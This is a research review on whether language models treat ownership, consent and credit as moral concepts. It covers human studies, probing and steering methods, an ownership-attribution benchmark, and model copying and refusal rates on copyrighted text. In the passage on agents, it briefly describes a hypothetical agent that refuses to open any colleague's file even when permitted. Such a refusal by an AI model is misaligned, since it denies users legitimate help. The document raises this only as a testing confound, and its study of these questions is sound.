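# Do Language Models Represent Ownership, Consent and Attribution as Moral Concepts?

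## Ownership, consent and credit as moral ideas, and the tests for them in a model

A large language model is a program that writes text and has learned from a large body of human writing which words tend to follow which. People use such models to summarize documents, draft reports and answer mail, and increasingly to carry out whole tasks with access to files and accounts. This work often involves other people's drafts, pictures, secrets and ideas. People rely mostly on three concepts to judge how someone has handled such things. Ownership is a claim to decide who may use, share or transfer a thing, a work or a piece of information. Consent is permission, from the person entitled to give it, that makes an otherwise wrong use or disclosure acceptable. Attribution, or credit, means saying whose work or idea something is. The law has its own versions of all three, but people also use them as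 moral concepts, meaning that they call conduct right or wrong on grounds that do not depend only on law, custom or instruction. Whether language models do anything comparable is an empirical question that researchers have only recently begun to study.

Suppose Ines is preparing a report and finds an unpublished draft by her colleague Tomas in a folder that her whole department can open. It contains a paragraph she could use almost word for word and an idea that would improve her conclusion. She has to work out whose draft it is, whether she may use it, and whom she must name if she does. These questions are easily confused, but answering one may not settle the others. The employer may hold the legal rights in the text while everybody in the office regards it as Tomas's. Tomas may say "take what you like" and still be angry to find his idea under Ines's name. Ines's ability to open the file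 doesn't answer any of these questions.

### How people decide what belongs to whom

Most children use possessive words by the age of two, according to *Exploring the first possessor bias in children*. *Who Is the Rightful Owner?* reviews research which found that preschoolers, and adults with no knowledge of property law, judge ownership on two grounds. One is first possession, meaning that an unowned object belongs to whoever had it first. The other is labor, meaning that a person can acquire a thing by making or reworking it. Three-year-olds also infer that a toy belongs to the person who lets others play with it, and by six children apply the same reasoning to intellectual property. *Chinese preschoolers' ownership reasoning based on first possession heuristic* notes that children can tell a gift from a theft from about the age of five.

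Possession and labor conflict as grounds for ownership when someone makes something new out of another person's material. Li and Dong (2023), in *How you get it matters*, gave Chinese adults such cases and varied how the maker got the material. Participants tended to side with the original owner if the maker had taken, stolen or borrowed it, but not if the maker had found it. So labor counts, but how much it counts depends on how the maker got the material. A model that had learned only the rule "the maker owns it" would give the wrong answer when the material was stolen.

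*Is Mind-Reading Involved in Ownership Judgments?* (Blazsek and Heintz, 2025) examines how much judgments about ownership depend on guessing what other people want. It reports three online experiments with a total of 1,246 adults. Each participant read a short story in which someone takes a cheap item, then said whether the taking was wrong and who owned the item now.

The first experiment (307 people) varied only the placement of an item. In one story, a train passenger leaves a newspaper on an empty seat, either by itself or among all his belongings, and a fellow passenger takes it. Nobody in the stories mentions permission, so readers inferred it from the placement. Across this and two similar stories, 16% called the taking wrong when the placement suggested that the owner was finished with the item, and 70% did when it suggested that he wasn't. The share who regarded the taker as the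 new owner was 70% in the first case and 38% in the second.

The second experiment (310 people) varied whether the taker knew of the owner's permission. In one story, a bowl of strawberries in an office fridge carries a note reading "Enjoy!". In the other version, the cleaners have thrown the note away, so the taker doesn't know that permission was given. The informed taker was condemned by 11% and the uninformed one by 31%, though this difference did not hold up in a regression that controlled for the scenario. The item now belonged to the taker according to 67% in the informed case and 60% in the uninformed case, a gap that chance could explain.

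The third experiment (629 people) used arbitrary customs, such as a fictional country where people in green coats get the window seat on trains. Participants condemned breaking the custom far more than keeping it. Knowledge of the custom raised condemnation of those who broke it from 45% to 67% and lowered condemnation of those who kept it from 30% to 18%. The two effects cancel when pooled, but they suggest that knowledge does affect judgments of wrongness, contrary to one reading that Blazsek and Heintz offer. Oddly, 80% named the knowing rule-breaker as the owner of what he had taken. Blazsek and Heintz attribute this to noise and also suspect that some people read "own" as "have in hand."

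The experiments suggest that judgments of wrongness and of ownership go together, but one does not simply follow from the other. Anyone testing a model therefore needs to ask "Was it wrong to take it?" and "Whose is it now?" separately, and to define the word "own".

### Why people forgive the copyist and condemn the plagiarist

People's intuitions about ideas and creative works often differ from the law. *The Property in Intellectual Property* (Darcy, Karabegovic and Mercier, 2026) cites a survey in which 78% of Americans considered violations of physical property a serious offense, but only 40% said the same of intellectual property. Yet people condemn a plagiarist who has broken no law. Darcy and colleagues explain both facts by what each act takes away. Ideas are non-rivalrous, so if Ines copies Tomas's idea, he still has it. Reputation, however, is rivalrous, because an audience can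 give full credit for a work only once. If Ines gets the praise for Tomas's idea, he misses out on it, and readers get a false picture of who is good at what.

The researchers first tested this on 657 US adults, each of whom read about two plagiarists and chose the worse. The stories differed only in the amount of misplaced reputation. Between 60% and 63% chose the plagiarist who deprived the creator of more gratitude, who received more unearned gratitude, or who came out looking more skilled. When the audiences differed in size, 72% chose the plagiarist who had fooled more people. These effects are moderate, since chance would give 50%, and the researchers concede that a forced choice can exaggerate them.

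In the second study, another 1,355 US adults each rated a single act. The researchers had chosen the acts so that law and reputation would often conflict.

| Act | Legal status assigned by the study | Share calling it unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a story built on a plot a coworker described aloud | Legal | 94% |
| Publishing a coworker's written story as one's own | Illegal | 95% |
| Claiming a forgotten author's century-old novel | Legal | 93% |
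| Passing off an AI-generated story as one's own | Ambiguous | 86% |
| Taking credit for a ghostwriter's book | Legal | 85% |
| Hiding behind a pen name to publish hateful work | Legal | 82% |
| Using a pen name for an uplifting book | Legal | 7% |
| Posting fan fiction or covers with full credit | Illegal | 4% |

Whether the audience ends up with a false belief about who deserves what predicts nearly all of the judgments in this table, while legal status predicts almost none. John Locke's argument that people own what their labor produces would also count against the fan writer, but participants did not judge him that way. Still, the contrast between 95% and 4% overstates the effect of credit alone, because the fan writer in the example story also adds a plot of his own, earns nothing and posts out of love for the series, and any of these might have softened the verdict. Darcy and colleagues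 also acknowledge that they simplified the law and do not know how people would trade money against recognition.

Four legal terms come up throughout the research on models. Copyright is the exclusive right, for a limited period, to copy, adapt and distribute a work, and it covers the expression of an idea rather than the idea. A license is the rights holder's permission to use the work on stated terms; the Creative Commons Attribution license, for example, allows almost any use as long as the user names the creator. The public domain consists of works that no copyright covers, often because the term has run out, and anyone may use them. Fair use is a US doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying, which courts assess by its purpose, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. The century-old novel shows how far these rules stand from the moral question. Anyone may print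 it, and 93% of participants still objected to the man who put his name on it. (Legal systems differ here, and some protect an author's claim to recognition much more firmly than US law does.)

### Moral norm, convention, law, instruction

Using Tomas's paragraph without acknowledgement might breach a moral norm, an office custom, copyright law and an explicit order from the head of department all at once. A verdict of "wrong" therefore doesn't show which of these produced it. To separate them, a researcher needs cases that breach some of these but not others, and a criterion for what makes a norm moral.

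The usual criteria come from the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel, who published *The Development of Social Knowledge* in 1983. According to the summary in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), people distinguish moral from conventional transgressions by seriousness, generality (whether the act is also wrong in other places) and independence from authority (whether it stays wrong if the person in charge allows it). If a head of department announced that staff could publish each other's ideas as their own, most people would presumably still think it wrong to do so. If she announced that file names no longer had to begin with the date, the old rule would lapse. Laws and instructions are easier to distinguish from moral rules. A law holds within a jurisdiction until a legislature or court changes it, and an instruction binds the person who received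 it until someone withdraws it.

Consent makes the authority criterion harder to apply. Tomas's "yes" does make it acceptable to use his draft, but a "yes" from someone with no claim to the draft does not, even though both people are saying that the use is allowed. A model with a moral concept of consent should treat the two differently, unlike a model that only reacts to words of permission.

Psychologists disagree about whether the line between moral and conventional rules is sharp. Some accounts treat moral judgment as one form of a broader capacity for judging by norms. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* uses Turiel's contrast to design controls without taking a side in this disagreement. The green-coat experiment gives some support to those who doubt that the line is sharp. Blazsek and Heintz interpret it, after the fact, as people giving moral weight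 to a rule that had none.

### When information may pass on

Asking who owns a secret settles little, unlike asking who owns a draft. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, the question is instead whether a flow of information follows the norms of the setting it came from. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) sets out the five parameters that any such norm must specify: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the attribute (the type of information) and the transmission principle (the condition under which it passes). The most familiar transmission principle is "with the subject's consent"; others are "in confidence" and "with notice".

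Suppose Tomas's draft includes a comment telling his supervisor that he is having medical treatment and needs two more weeks. Tomas is both subject and sender, the supervisor is the recipient, the attribute is a health condition, and the transmission principle is confidence, for planning the work. This flow is appropriate. The supervisor then explains the delay to a client by mentioning the treatment. The subject and attribute are the same, but the sender and recipient have changed and the information is no longer kept in confidence, so the second flow breaks the norm of the first. If Tomas had said "feel free to tell them," the transmission principle would be consent and the disclosure would be appropriate. Labeling health information "sensitive" does not distinguish these three cases, because the label applies to all of them. Engelmann and Nissenbaum make the same complaint about companies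 that defend their data collection by calling the data "publicly available," which specifies one parameter and omits the rest.

Turiel's problem of separating morality from convention also applies to privacy norms. Engelmann and Nissenbaum note that a privacy norm may describe what people conventionally do, prescribe something with moral weight, or both. They consider a norm legitimate if it supports the purposes and values of its setting, as medical confidentiality supports health care. A model could therefore reproduce every customary flow of information correctly and still have learned only conventions.

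### Four tests of what a model represents

The claim that a model "represents" consent or ownership can mean several things, some much stronger than others. A model passes the verdict test if its judgments match people's and change for the same reasons. It passes the readout test if a researcher can recover the relevant distinction, such as whether someone consented, from the model's hidden states, which are the vectors of numbers it computes for each word at each layer. It passes the intervention test if changing those states changes its judgments. It passes the action test if the concept governs what the model does when nobody has raised it.

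A good way to run the verdict test is with a minimal pair, two prompts that differ only in the feature under study. The newspaper with and without the passenger's belongings is nearly one. Most of the direct evidence on ownership consists of verdicts, including a study of how 24 model configurations assign contested objects. Verdicts are easy to collect, but they are the weakest of the four kinds of evidence.

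*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) makes the fullest case against relying on these tests. It surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one scored verdicts, and three quarters compared the answers with some reference standard, often the opinions of paid crowdworkers. None checked whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that produced its verdict. Nearly all used prepackaged scenarios, in which the experimenter has already picked out the morally relevant facts. A model given the vignette "Ines copied Tomas's unpublished idea without asking him" doesn't have to notice the moral question itself. In a real folder of two hundred files, it would have to notice that one of them raises a question, with nothing to flag it.

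*Discerning What Matters*, a companion paper by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), argues by analogy that predicting what people call wrong is different from reasoning about it. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, and nobody would credit it with understanding mathematics. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *Nature*, use the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning without understanding. One symptom in older models was a failure to apply principles to cases. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature summary from Lazar's MINT Lab, reports that the abstract values GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed explained 1% to 10% of the variation in their concrete judgments, compared with 17% to 38% for humans.

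Kilov and colleagues also measured the effect of prepackaging. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 analyzed 12 standard vignettes, and about 590 people compared their answers in pairs with those of lay people. No model did worse than the lay people on any of five dimensions of moral reasoning. The researchers then wrote 12 new cases without morally loaded words and added irrelevant detail. On these, three of the six models did significantly worse than the lay people at identifying what mattered morally. The drop was moderate. The weakest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a score equivalent to winning about 41% of direct comparisons with the lay answer. The comparison also favored the lay people, because the researchers had picked the best human response to each case.

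That result largely no longer holds for newer models. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes a later test with 1,000 cases and three kinds of distraction, including a surrounding chat transcript. Frontier models identified much the same moral features with the distractions as without. Lazar considers spotting such features in written vignettes close to solved, but allows that the test may be too easy to separate good models from very good ones. Only the critique's point about verdicts still holds. A correct answer to a question about consent, even a long and well-argued one, does not show what inside the model produced it or what the model would do with a real folder.

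The readout test checks whether a model's hidden states distinguish use with permission from use without it. A researcher feeds the model many labeled prompts, half of each kind, and records the hidden state *h* for each. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns a weight for every number in *h*, adds a constant to the weighted sum, *w·h + b*, and predicts "permitted" if the total is positive. If the probe also classifies new prompts correctly, the hidden states carry the distinction, and the weights *w* define a direction associated with it. This requires access to the model's internals, so most outside researchers work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses six such probes, one for each category in a psychological theory of moral values, and starts from the observation that detecting moral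 content is an easy test to pass. One reason is that a probe may succeed by picking up the word "stole." Another is that hidden states can contain information the model never uses.

Steering and activation patching address the second of these problems by changing the model while it runs. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction *v* to the hidden state *h*, giving *h + αv*, and checks whether the answer changes. If *v* is a direction for consent, adding it should make the model's judgment of a borrowed draft less harsh without changing its judgment of a factual error in the draft. A random direction of the same size is a useful control, because a large enough change in any direction will disturb a model's output.

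Activation patching works with a minimal pair. Suppose the model gives "wrong" a 90% probability when Tomas has not been asked and 20% when he has agreed. The researcher runs the first prompt again, but replaces one component's output with its output from the second prompt. If the probability of "wrong" falls to 55%, that component accounts for half of the difference between the two answers. Repeating this for each component shows where in the model the verdict depends on consent.

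Such a map does not show that the components are moral. According to *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, most earlier work called a component moral because it responded differently to moral and neutral inputs, or because changing it changed a moral answer. But such a component might respond the same way to a breach of etiquette, or to any question about rules. The paper therefore runs matched comparisons with non-moral norms and checks whether the effect depends on a moral word in the prompt. For consent, the natural control is a permission with no moral weight, such as a board game's rules allowing a move.

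The action test concerns agents, models that carry out a task over several steps with tools such as file access or email. An agent might be asked to finish Ines's report, with access to the shared folder but no mention of Tomas. The test is whether it copies his paragraph without credit, cites him, or asks first. Lazar separates analytical competence (knowing which reasons support which action) from behavioral competence (being disposed to act on them) and observes that either can exist without the other. Snoswell and colleagues go further and hold that current models understand morality far better than they behave. Good behavior is also ambiguous evidence, so a fair test has to include cases where the agent has permission to use the work. An agent that refused to open any colleague's file would never plagiarize anyone, but it would also refuse to help even when Tomas had written "please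 use this" at the top of the page.

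## How models decide who owns a contested object

The most thorough verdict test on ownership so far is the Competing Ownership Attribution Task, introduced in *Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It consists of 42 short scenarios in which two or more people each have a decent claim to the same thing. In each scenario, the respondent divides 100 points among the claimants according to how strongly the thing belongs to each of them.

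The scenarios cover five kinds of conflict:

- **Acquisition.** Someone digs a piece of amber out of the sand on a public beach, a wave carries it off before she can pick it up, and a stranger finds it.
- **Transfer.** A borrower pretends to own a music box and sells it at a normal price to a buyer who notices nothing wrong.
- **Possession and care.** A finder looks after a lost dog for years, and then the owner recognizes it in the street.
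- **Origins and contributions.** One person weaves a rabbit out of another person's grass.
- **Collective property.** A dragon-boat team splits in two, leaving a single team flag.

Xiao and colleagues gave the task to 108 adults recruited in China and to 24 model configurations (a model together with its settings). The models ranged from GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, to systems from the summer of 2026 such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Each configuration answered every scenario five times, each time in a fresh context, for a total of 5,040 answers. The prompts were in Chinese and asked for a judgment on the facts supplied rather than a legal conclusion. The human participants, but not the models, also read that "belonging" means owning a thing, not merely holding or using it. This explanation removes an ambiguity that troubled Blazsek and Heintz.

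### Close to people, and closer to one another

Xiao and colleagues compare two answers by their total variation distance. If one answer gives claimant *i* the share *pᵢ* and the other gives *qᵢ*, the distance is

*d = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|*

The distance between two answers is the share of the points that would have to move to turn one into the other. In one scenario, a smith forges a sword from someone else's iron, and the human answers fall into two groups. The typical answer in the smaller group gives the smith 14 points and the owner of the iron 86, while the typical answer in the larger group gives them 70 and 30. The distance between these answers is ½ (|0.14 − 0.70| + |0.86 − 0.30|) = 0.56. The models' typical answer also gives the smith 70 points, so its distance is 0 from the larger group's answer and 0.56 from the smaller group's.

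Similarity is one minus the average distance over all 42 scenarios. It is 0.700 between two people, 0.698 between a person and a model, and 0.829 between two models. On average, two people place about 30 of the 100 points differently, and two models about 17.

The near tie between the first two figures is less impressive than it looks. Suppose that 40% of people gave the smith 14 points and 60% gave him 70. Two people picked at random would then differ by 0.27 on average, while a model that always answered 70 would differ from a random person by 0.22 on average. A model that reliably gave the majority's answer should therefore differ from people less than they differ from one another. The tested models don't, because their average judgments also differ from the human averages.

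| Contested thing | Whose share | People's typical answer | Models' typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit woven from another's grass | The weaver | 90 | 80 |
| Sword forged from another's iron | The smith | Two groups: 14 and 70 | 70 |
| Tent that a couple shared | The partner who bought it | Two groups: 51 and 100 | 70 |
| Amber lost to a wave | The later finder | 100 | Two groups: 40 and 70 |
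| Cottage that someone else occupied for years | The original owner | 89 | 45 |
| Piano given for a music class that was then canceled | The donor | 85 | Two groups: 15 and 60 |
| Phone number reassigned by mistake | The first user | Three groups: 0, 50 and 100 | 25 |

Models reached a single shared judgment in 28 scenarios, while people did so in 18. People split into distinct camps in 14 scenarios and models in only five, and no scenario split both groups. In 11 of the 14 scenarios that divided people, the models agreed on one answer. That answer was sometimes one camp's view, as with the sword, but with the tent it was a compromise that neither camp held.

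Individual model answers also spread the points more evenly than people's answers do. Xiao and colleagues measure this by normalized entropy, *−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k* for *k* claimants, which is 0 when one claimant gets everything and 1 when all get the same. The average was 0.788 for models and 0.506 for people. Between two claimants, those values correspond to splits of roughly 76–24 and 89–11. This evenness is hard to interpret. Xiao and colleagues intend the points to express the strength of each claim, but the prompt doesn't rule out using them to express doubt. A model that gives the tent's buyer 70 points may be recognizing joint ownership or hedging.

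The uniformity is not an artifact of averaging each model's five answers, since it remains when the answers are compared one by one. Nor is it peculiar to ownership. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and a sample of people how much of something would be legally reasonable, in 25 different situations. The spread of answers differed significantly on 20 of them, mostly because the models clustered. Asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering, nearly every model answered 24. (There were exceptions: models disagreed more than people about how long a government may detain an immigrant before removal.)

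*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) suggests one cause. Developers often train a model using a reward model, which scores its answers. Reward models tend to give quite different scores to answers that people consider equally good, which teaches the model being trained to prefer one of them. Nobody has checked whether this explains the ownership results.

Models do differ, however. In the ownership task, answers from different configurations were about 1.8 times as far apart as repeated answers from the same one. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models rank 140 moral statements by priority and found marked differences between model families. A strict ranking forces a model to choose between competing values, whereas dividing 100 points lets it compromise. Some of the agreement about ownership may therefore come from the format.

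### What moves the models' judgments

In the creation scenarios, one person makes an object from material that another person claims, and the material ranges from grass through iron to gold. Both people and models give the maker less as the material becomes more valuable. From the grass rabbit to the gold necklace, the maker's average share falls by 43 points among people and by 21 among models. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models weigh creative work more consistently, while people pay more attention to the value of the material. The models' tendency to split evenly could explain some of the gap, since answers that stay near the middle vary less. The scenarios also differ in the object and the craft, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the material's price.

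A tendency to split points evenly can't explain the effect of public recognition, because recognition moves models and people in opposite directions. When others in the scenario have come to regard a later holder as the owner, models give that holder 16 points more than in related scenarios without recognition, while people give about 4 points fewer. In the cottage scenario, which includes recognition, the original owner inherited the cottage and kept the papers, but a stranger who thought it abandoned moved in, repaired it and lived there for many years, until the neighbors took him for the owner. People gave the original owner 89 points, and models gave 45.

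This bears on whether ownership is a moral concept in these models, because a claim that grows when the neighbors accept it rests partly on convention, and the models gave convention more weight than people did. But the models may instead have absorbed a legal rule. Many legal systems eventually give title to someone who has occupied land openly for long enough, and models may have applied that rule even though the prompt included a statement that this was not a test of legal knowledge. They may also have read "belong" more loosely, without the explanation that the human participants received. The scenarios differ in other details too, so recognition may not be the only cause.

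The gap between models and people was widest, on average, in the transfer scenarios, which depend heavily on consent. Xiao and colleagues measured it by energy distance, which compares the full range of answers from two groups and is lower when they are more alike. The average was 0.509 for transfers and 0.336 overall. Among individual models, Qwen 3.8 Max came closest to people, at 0.187, and Gemma 3 12B was furthest away, at 0.522. When the borrower sold something without the owner's permission, people favored the original owner more than models did. Models were also more willing than people to let the recipient keep the piano after the purpose of the gift had fallen through. Whether models undervalue consent is worth testing directly with minimal pairs, such as a sale with and without the owner's agreement, because a few scenarios about sales and gifts can't establish it.

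Both people and models treat caring for a living thing as a ground for ownership. When a couple separates, both give a stronger claim to a partner who looked after a dog than to one who merely shared an ordinary object, and the difference is about the same size for each group. When a dog or object was lost and someone else kept it for years, people still give a much stronger claim to someone who cared for a dog than to someone who kept an object, but models distinguish much less between the two.

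So the models' answers respond to grounds for ownership that people would recognize, including labor, the value of the material, long possession and care. A rule such as "the maker owns it" would not account for all of these. The weight given to each ground differs, and agreement in one scenario does not reliably predict agreement in another.

### The missing questions about reasons and wrongdoing

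The prompt told models to return only the scores, without reasons. A model that gives the smith 70 points may be rewarding his labor, or following a pattern in stories about craftsmen. Asking for reasons would not settle which, because the stated reason might not be the one that produced the answer. But it can reveal differences between models that give the same verdict. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik et al., 2026) compared seven models with human annotators on 500 moral questions. Three leading models matched the majority verdict 88% to 89% of the time, but often chose different reasons for it.

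One of their items involves theft. Someone is asked whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth and answers, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong. The models detected the theft but missed its relation to the duty to pay. In the same group of questions, the annotators' most common moral ground was keeping promises, which the models chose much less often. The human data come from only five annotators, three for each item, but a similar mismatch could easily affect the ownership scores.

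The task covers who owns the object now, but not whether it was wrong to take it, and people's answers to those two questions don't always match. *People Have Systematically Different Ownership Intuitions in Seemingly Simple Cases* (Zhang, Bloom and Jara-Ettinger, 2024) found that US adults held sharply opposed views about some simple transfers and overestimated how far others agreed with them. Their views about who owned the object predicted whether they thought it acceptable to use, alter or destroy it. Xiao and colleagues did not test for such a link in models, so a model could give the smith 70 points and still judge it acceptable for the owner of the iron to take the sword.

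### Ideas, data and creative works

Most of the contested things in the task are everyday objects, and some are animals or plants. A company's social media account and the reassigned phone number are the closest to information, but they are like objects in that one party's control excludes the other's. Two people can use the same idea at once, so dividing 100 points between Tomas and Ines would make sense for credit for an idea but not for its use.

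No published study appears to have asked models to judge which of several claimants owns an idea, data or a creative work, but researchers have asked people related questions. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, Jessica He, Stephanie Houde and Justin Weisz (2025) surveyed 155 knowledge workers about credit for writing produced together with an AI system. The workers gave the AI less credit than a human partner for an equivalent contribution. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024) examines whom laypeople regard as the author of an AI-generated image and who they think should have the right to copy it.

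The closest experiment with models concerns credit for lifting boxes. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues described pairs of contestants to three OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation. Each contestant's force was his strength multiplied by his effort, so a contestant of strength 10 at 30% effort exerted the same force as one of strength 5 at 60%. When the lift succeeded, the models gave such a pair about equal credit, whereas people gave more to the weaker contestant who tried harder. GPT-4's credit scores still correlated at 0.90 with people's, so the high correlation did not mean that both assigned credit on the same basis. A follow-up with ten models, *Actual or counterfactual?*, found that the difference appears when a team fails rather than when it succeeds, so it may matter more for blame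 than for credit.

A developer's experiment comes closer to intellectual work. The DropTimes' *Experiment Finds LLM Bias in Drupal Core Contribution Credit Attribution* describes how Theodore Biadala tested whether models could assign credit in Drupal, an open-source software project that formally credits discussion, documentation and coordination as well as code. On 400 past issues, the models were more likely to credit people who had written code than those who had contributed in other ways. The bias persisted when he put the project's guidelines in the prompt and after he trained models on 4,000 earlier examples. The test measured how well models reproduce one community's rules for credit, so it doesn't show whether they would think it unfair to leave somebody out.

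## How chat models treat copyrighted text and images

In the ownership task, models judged what other people had done, but when a user asks a chatbot for song lyrics, the model itself would do the copying. The user may name a work, so that the model has to produce the text from memory. Or the user may paste the work or upload a picture of the page, and ask the model to repeat it, extract a sentence, paraphrase it or translate it. Researchers usually count it in a model's favor when it doesn't output a copy. However, only a learned refusal could reflect a norm, and a copy can also fail to appear because a filter blocked the output or because the model never memorized the text.

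### Refusals, filters and gaps in memory

Gaps in memory are easy to mistake for restraint. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *CopyBench*, gave models the first 200 words of a passage from one of 16 copyrighted novels and compared the continuation with the novel's next 50 words. They measured the overlap with ROUGE-L, a standard score that finds the longest series of words occurring in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that series has *L* words, the output *X* words and the source *Y* words, then

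*precision = L/X, recall = L/Y, score = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)*

Chen and colleagues counted a model's continuation of a novel as a literal copy if it scored above 0.8. A 50-word continuation with 45 of the novel's words in the right order scores 0.9. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 produced a literal copy on 0.2% of prompts, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so on 10.5%. Both were base models, which have had no training to refuse anything, and the smaller one copied less because it had memorized fewer novels.

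The version of the large model that Meta trained to follow instructions also copied on just 0.2% of prompts. Here training made the difference, but Chen and colleagues could not tell how, because Meta's training data are not public. The tuned model also did worse on factual questions about the books, so weaker recall, rather than refusal, may explain part of the change.

The researchers then gave the large base model a filter that rejects any next word that would complete a sequence found in the protected text. Literal copying fell from 10.5% to 0.6%, and the model answered factual questions about the books as well as before. The filter didn't change the model itself, but someone who saw only the outputs of the small model, the tuned model and the filtered model would find them almost equally well behaved.

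### Does a copyright notice make a difference?

A model doesn't need to have memorized a text that the user supplies. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?*, tested six models on supplied text with 43,200 simulated queries. Each query contained up to 1,000 words from a book, film script, news article or software manual, with an instruction to repeat, extract, paraphrase or translate the text. The excerpt carried its original copyright notice, only the words "All Rights Reserved", or no notice.

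Five of the six models behaved much the same regardless of the notice. GPT-4 Turbo copied less with the generic notice and slightly less still with the original one. It refused 53% of requests to repeat a text, but 19% of requests to translate, 5% to extract and none to paraphrase. The researchers suspect that developers less often train models to refuse the other tasks than to refuse plain repetition.

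A different team, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), ran a larger version of this test in *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, using 12 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They showed the models 250 book excerpts, news articles, song lyrics and pieces of code documentation as images. They tested each without a copyright notice and with four kinds of notice, which used either generic or original wording and appeared either in the image or in the accompanying text. With four tasks, each phrased ten ways, this made 50,000 queries.

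| Model | Repeat | Extract | Paraphrase | Translate | Average, no notice | Average, original notice in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 53% | 8% | 95% | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 2% | 6% | 12% | 22% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 7% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Eight open-weight models | 2–11% | 2–4% | 0–2% | 3–14% | 3–7% | 2–10% |

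The four separate-task columns give refusal rates without a notice. GPT-4o already refused most requests, so adding a notice could not raise its rate much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused four times as often when shown the original notice. All 12 models are now out of date, so these figures should not be read as describing the chatbots of late 2026.

The researchers conclude that detailed notices work better than generic ones. Claude refused more often with detailed notices (28% against 19% when the notice was in the text), as did GPT-4o by a smaller margin (73% against 68%). But five of the eight open-weight models refused slightly less often with detailed notices. The researchers also base their conclusion on overlap scores, which fell for nine of the 12 models when any notice was present.

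A low overlap score can mean either that a model refused to copy a text or that it couldn't read it. When asked to repeat a text, GPT-4o mini and the open-weight LLaVA-1.5 13B both scored about 42%. But GPT-4o mini refused 69% of the time and LLaVA only 10%, so LLaVA's low score presumably reflects trouble reading the picture. The refusal rates may also include some failures of this kind, because GPT-4, which classified the answers, was instructed to count irrelevant ones as refusals. Its classifications matched human ones in 99% of a sample of 300, but a refusal rate of 2% or 3% may still consist largely of muddled answers.

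Xu and colleagues also built a safeguard called CopyGuard. It searches the picture for a copyright notice and, if it finds none, looks up the source on the web. It separately checks whether the request risks infringement. If the work is protected and the request is risky, it sends the model a reminder that explains the problem. With CopyGuard, Gemini's average refusal rate for pictures without a notice rose from 1% to 62%. Gemini may have been able to decline such requests already but not treated an ordinary book page as a reason to, or it may have followed the reminder as it would any other instruction.

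Both studies treat compliance as a potential violation, which is debatable. A user who pastes an article into a chat already has it, so repeating it back takes nothing from its author. Many of the extraction prompts asked for a single sentence, and a translation may be the only way for the user to read the piece. A model that complied with all these requests might have a good concept of ownership without classing private use as wrong. Refusal rates, whether low or high, are therefore weak evidence of whether a model has the concept.

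### Plots, characters and style

A writer who refrained from copying text out of respect for its author would presumably not take the plot either. Darcy and colleagues found that people object to taking a coworker's plot, so a test of copying that covers only matching words misses something people care about.

*CopyBench* therefore included a second test. Models were given the beginning of a story based on an event from one of 118 copyrighted novels and asked to continue it as an original story. Chen and colleagues then counted how many of the novel's main events and characters appeared. The large Llama 3 base model exceeded the threshold of five events in 6.9% of stories and the threshold of three characters in 15.6%. The filter that had nearly eliminated literal copying left these rates almost unchanged, at 7.2% and 15.5%. An instruction not to copy existing works had no consistent effect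 either. GPT-4 Turbo copied wording less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.4% against 2.0%), but copied events more often (3.4% against 1.5%).

The event figures are probably too high, since human readers judged that about a third of the events the automatic checker found were not there. Character names were easier to check, and 93% of those matches were right. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the difference between copying words and copying a story does not depend on the model's age.

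*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) measures stylistic similarity with PSALM, a framework in which a language model compares two texts on ten points drawn from EU copyright doctrine. Six concern similarity: writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and the fictional world. The other four are parody, pastiche, quotation and stock elements of a genre, any of which may excuse a resemblance. The EU relies on defined exceptions like these instead of a general fair use test. Each comparison receives one of five scores, from 0 (clearly different) to 1 (nearly identical).

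One study fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 500 passages by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900, in modern translation. For one group of passages in English, the average style score rose from 0.18 to 1.00 after fine-tuning. The researchers then applied "unlearning", further training meant to remove those passages. The model no longer produced exact copies, but its style scores fell only to between roughly 0.25 and 0.35.

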